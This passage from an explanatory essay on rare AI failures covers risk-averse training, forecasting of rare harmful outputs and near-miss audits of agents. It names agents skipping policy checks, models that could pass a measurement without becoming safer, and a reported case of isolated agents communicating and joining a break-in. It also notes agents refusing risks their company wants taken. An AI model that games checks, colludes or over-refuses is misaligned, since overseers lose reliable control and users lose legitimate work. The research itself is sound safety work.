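On film reviews, training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers but lowered the broader average. The size of that drop is uncertain because the review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. On the other task, training on the worst answers improved both the worst answers and the average. But that task measured only harmlessness, which a model can achieve by giving useless answers.

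Safe RLHF, a common training method, limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the new model with the original at every level of harmfulness, and can give the worst answers extra weight. When they put all the weight on the worst answers, 97% of answers were safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF and 55% before either method, but answers were less helpful and slightly more harmful on average. A gentler weighting reached 96% with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. However, they measured safety with the same program they had used in training. When a different judge compared answers to unfamiliar harmful requests, it rated the version weighted toward the worst answers better in 29% of cases, Safe RLHF better in 25%, and the rest as ties.

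Extra weight on the worst cases can also fail to prevent the disaster a developer has in mind. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes agents that defend a simulated computer network. Agents trained with this extra weight had catastrophic episodes 9% of the time, compared with 1.5% for agents trained on the average return. Agents trained under a limit on operating costs had none, but their returns were lower, both on average and in their worst 10% of episodes. The paper defines a catastrophe by a threshold on alerts rather than by a low return. If a company can specify the event it wants to prevent, a direct limit on that event may work better than a general aversion to bad results.

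Rare answers are also hard to train on because they seldom appear in the samples. If 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous and the program samples eight answers to a prompt, it will see a dangerous one about once in 1,250 tries. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns to generate bad answers more often, giving the main model more of them to learn from. The extra effort to prevent bad answers doesn't always lower average performance. *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective made models better at reasoning tasks with checkable answers, partly by keeping them from becoming overconfident too early.

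Instructing a model to be cautious takes far fewer resources than training it to be, but it did little in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. When they told a model without that training how risk-averse to be, its worst 20% of answers scored 0.98 for harmlessness, compared with 8.54 for their trained model. Larger models follow instructions better, so the gap may be smaller for them.

### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

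Companies test a model before releasing it, often with only one answer to each prompt. This can miss rare harmful answers, just as a forecast of the most likely outcome can miss rare severe ones. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of the requests. When it picked words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

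Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt is impractical, so Angell and colleagues generate answers with a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the less safe version as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to reach the same estimates. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts that users will write.

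Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of all those prompts from a much smaller test. For each test prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They can often calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, without waiting for a bad answer. They then turn it into a score:

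s = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The forecast for n prompts is the score that only 1 prompt in n should exceed.

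Suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 1 in 10⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
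| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A company that tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no bad answers, but it should still expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce one about once in 60 tries.

In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of test sizes. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The method made this error in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

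A factor of ten is still a large error if the company wants to compare expected losses. The forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts. The method assumes, too, that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts users will send.

Even with the same mix, the forecast can fail if the test misses a rare kind of prompt. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million prompts from users will include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found errors of this sort with real prompts that someone had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The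 forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and in one case, which they chose because the error was large, the true probability was about 60 times the forecast.

### Making failures easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the formula, because a better formula can't solve this problem if ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare ones. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They use the test to forecast the highest risks in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

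A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one version of the experiment, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. To prevent this, the main method uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a language model a secret password and told it never to reveal it. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for simply training the model not to reveal the password. Both methods made leaks far less likely.

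The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simple game where an agent must avoid traps, the new training cut the error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training for a higher reward. With a further correction to the forecasts, the new training cut the error 52-fold and ordinary training cut it 26-fold. On the toxic prompts, early attempts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, cut the error about 3-fold, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of new prompts.

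A company could use this method to make later tests of the same system more reliable. But the company would need examples of the rare prompts for training, so the method can't protect against a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of. A premortem might suggest prompts to include. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

A model may also learn to pass the measurement without becoming safer. In the password experiment, the risk score covered only the first word or part of a word in each reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one size of model. The original had leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained version never did.

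### Successes that depended on luck

An agent can also reach the right result in a way that would often go wrong, and most tests record only the result. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed eight benchmarks for language models in finance and judged that only one took account of safety risks. The others measured accuracy or investment performance. Three of them recorded the largest fall in an investment's value, but this measures only bad outcomes, so it can't reveal an agent that skipped a safety check and still made money.

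*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find cases where an agent skips a check but still gets the right result. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. An agent that takes the customer's word and cancels without looking up the booking date gets full marks if the customer was telling the truth.

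The method first turns the airline's written policy into code that checks each action before it changes any data. After a conversation ends, a program finds every such action and reruns the check. It records which facts the check looks up, then searches the earlier part of the conversation to see whether the agent also looked them up, in the same way or another. If the agent didn't, the program counts a near miss.

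Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks, for 200 runs per model. Among the runs that changed data, between 8% and 17% contained a near miss even though the final result was correct.

The danger depends on how often the unchecked fact is wrong. If an agent skips the check in 10% of cancellations and 2% of customers give the wrong date, it will break the rule in 0.2% of cancellations. A test with honest customers would show no violations. If people learned that the agent sometimes skips the check, many more might lie, and the failure rate could rise towards 10%.

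Near misses of this kind differ in how much harm they could have caused. A mistaken refund costs little, and the airline can often recover the money. The measure counts that mistake the same as a triage agent's decision to discharge a patient without opening the blood test result, so a company should also record how bad each failure could have been. The measure covers only written rules that the agent could have checked.

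### Expected, stressed and tail loss

The company now has to decide whether its test results justify using the system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for linking tests to such decisions, recommends keeping three figures separate: the expected loss, the stressed loss in a stated severe scenario, and a measure of tail loss such as expected shortfall. The company can estimate the stressed loss without assigning the scenario a probability, but it needs a credible distribution of losses to calculate a tail measure. If it doesn't have one, it should say so instead of inventing a figure.

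A hypothetical group of hospitals sees 500 patients with chest pain each day, 2% of whom are having a heart attack. It uses the better of the two models described earlier, which has an average loss of 4.4 per patient.

| Figure | Result for one day |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2,200 |
| Stressed loss, if a faulty update labels everyone "well" | 10,000 |
| Tail loss | No figure, because nobody knows how often updates fail this badly |

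Even with the last row empty, the hospitals can decide whether a safeguard against a faulty update is worth its cost. The faulty update adds 7,800 to the usual loss, so a safeguard that reliably prevents it and costs 10 a day is worth having if the chance of such an update is above about 1 in 780 per day. The hospitals then only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that level.

Srivastava applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to claims about failure rates, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. The company should choose its limit before the test. If there are too few results to support the claim, it remains "unresolved", and the company must not treat it as safe.

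Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail together 2% of the time. If their failures can share a cause, both could fail together as much as 10% of the time. Srivastava advises assuming 10% unless tests show that the safeguards are independent.

These rules are stricter than most current practice, but nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions. Srivastava says the framework has not been empirically validated. A company could also follow every rule and still run poor tests.

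### How wording changes a model's choices

A model may treat the same risk differently depending on how it is worded. Suppose one operation would save 40 of 100 patients for certain, while a riskier one has a 40% chance of saving all 100. Saying that 60 patients will die under the first option doesn't change the facts, but it makes many people more willing to choose the riskier operation.

Language models can show the same effect very strongly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Gernand, 2026) reports 11,519 choices from models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the question described losses than when it described gains. A developer who stresses what people could lose in order to make an agent more careful might therefore lead it to take more risks.

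The effect shrank when the models first read more information about the options. But most of that information counted against the risky option, and the format of the question also changed, so it isn't clear how much the reading itself helped. Gernand also tested 198 students. Those who had read little or nothing extra showed a 19-point difference, but they always answered the questions about gains first, so the comparison with the models is rough. The models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

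*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models choices between options with the same expected value. It found that both the story around a choice and whether the choice involved gains or losses affected how much risk the models took. It attributes this to models learning human attitudes to risk from human language.

Both experiments are about wording. To find out how a model responds to rarity, testers should also change the probability while keeping the expected loss the same. For example, they could offer a choice between a certain loss of 12 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, then replace the gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000. The gamble's expected loss is 10 both times, so a system that minimizes expected loss should accept it both times. A system that accepts only the second gamble is ignoring small probabilities, and one that accepts only the first is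 giving the rare disaster extra weight.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides multiple-choice questions that could help test AI systems for rare failures. The questions are set in high-risk situations and cover 28 tendencies, including risk aversion. The team has not yet published scores for any model, and the questions need more checking. When a second model judged what range of levels of a tendency each question tested, its answer matched the intended range exactly only 31% of the time, though it was within one level at both ends 83% of the time.

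A company can avoid part of the problem by asking the model only for a probability and using ordinary code to compare the expected losses. The wording of the prompt then can't affect the choice directly, but it may still affect the probability, and so may a model's tendency to consider only the most extreme version of a harm.

### Limits, approval and abstaining

Some rare failures will remain after this training and testing, so the company also has to limit what the agent can do. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those software can reverse automatically, those people can reverse with some effort, and those nobody can reverse. For the triage agent, drafting a note is in the first class and giving a drug is in the last. The company decides which classes need a person's approval and enforces this with software that the model can't override. The airline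 checks described above can work the same way, by blocking a cancellation until the agent has looked up the date.

Approval takes time, so the company can't require it for everything. Checking an action is worthwhile if

cost of the check < chance of a serious error × loss from the error × chance that the reviewer catches it

If 1 in 1,000 irreversible actions is a serious error that causes a loss of 50,000, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors, checking each action is worth up to 40. If tired reviewers approve almost everything and catch only 10%, it is worth up to 5. Srivastava recommends measuring the share they catch by planting errors among the real cases while reviewers work at their normal pace. A reviewer who can't stop an action shouldn't count as a safeguard.

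Another option is for the agent to abstain and pass a difficult case to someone else. Suppose that a doctor's assessment costs 3, catches 90% of heart attacks and raises no false alarms. If the chance of a heart attack is p, the expected losses are

discharge: 1,000p

observation: 12

ask the doctor: 3 + 110.8p

The last formula includes the 10% of heart attacks that the doctor would miss. Asking the doctor is best when p is between about 0.3% and 8%. The agent should recommend discharge below that range and observation above it. On a busy night, when the doctor's time is worth 10 instead of 3, the range narrows to between 1.1% and 1.8%. An agent that always asks when it is unsure would take the doctor away from sicker patients.

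A person who takes over from an agent needs enough information to decide well. The short lists of answers described earlier can fail to provide this by leaving out the right answer.

The company can also limit how many patients an agent affects. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses a mathematical model to calculate how much benefit is lost by doing this when nobody knows whether an AI system is helping its users or working against them. In one example, 25% of patients need a risky treatment, and doctors know this percentage but not which patients need it. Treating someone who needs it gains 1, and treating someone who doesn't loses 1. Without the AI, the doctors treat nobody.

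If the AI has enough information to pick out a quarter of the patients, the best result is a gain of 25 per 100 patients, if it picks exactly the right ones. The worst is a loss of 25, if it picks people who don't need treatment and the total still looks correct. If the AI can pick out only 1% of patients, the most it can gain or lose is 1 per 100. The tighter limit prevents most of the possible harm but also gives up most of the possible benefit.

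In this simple case, a designer who weighs the two results by their probabilities should give the AI either full information or none. A partial limit, like the financial limit that Knight Capital failed to connect to its trading system, makes sense for a designer who can't accept a loss above a certain size. The model is deliberately based on the worst possible AI, but most rare failures come from mistakes, which are easier to detect than a system that lies to fit the records.

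Limits on each agent may not be enough if many agents fail together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during a security test and joined a break-in at another company. A company that runs many copies of one model therefore needs to limit what they can do in total and be able to stop them all at once.

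### Whose attitude to risk?

All these settings depend on how much risk is acceptable, and people disagree about that. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk an agent should follow. They say an agent could be seen either as a proxy for the user, which should take the risks the user would take, or as an off-the-shelf tool, with an attitude to risk that the developer chooses and users can accept or reject. The research organization Rethink Priorities carried out the project with a grant from OpenAI.

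The case for following the user is strongest when the user bears the loss. A developer with a million customers might reasonably look at the average, but each customer has only one set of savings. Suppose an agent can bet a person's savings of $20,000 with a 60% chance of doubling them and a 40% chance of losing everything. The average gain is $4,000. If the agents of a million customers each took this bet independently, the customers would gain about $4 billion in total, but about 400,000 would lose all their savings. A cautious user therefore has good reason to want an agent that refuses the bet.

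A reckless user has a weaker claim if other people could get hurt. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents could threaten society, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible for the harm. Developers also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which gives them a reason to set limits for everyone. But a developer worried about lawsuits might choose limits that are too strict for users' own good.

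It seems sensible to let users decide about losses that fall on them and have developers set a minimum level of caution about harm to others. A patient could choose to go home despite a small risk of a heart attack, but couldn't tell the agent to ignore the risk of infecting other people. A developer might build this with an adjustable model like the one Liu and colleagues trained, letting users choose how much weight to give the worst results within a range the developer allows. The developer would still have to decide on the range, and probably answer to a regulator for it.

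The agent also needs to learn the user's attitude to risk. It could imitate the user's past choices, follow a written instruction, or ask the user questions. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that some ways of collecting this information are much more reliable than others. Gernand's results suggest that an agent that asks only about gains may get a different answer from one that asks only about losses.

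An agent can even end up with an attitude to risk that nobody chose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when they run out of resources. Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent $1,000 and shuts it down if the money runs out. The company can easily afford to lose $1,000, but losing it ends the agent's task. Like the agents near ruin described earlier, the agent may therefore refuse risks that the company would want it to take, or gamble with its last few dollars.
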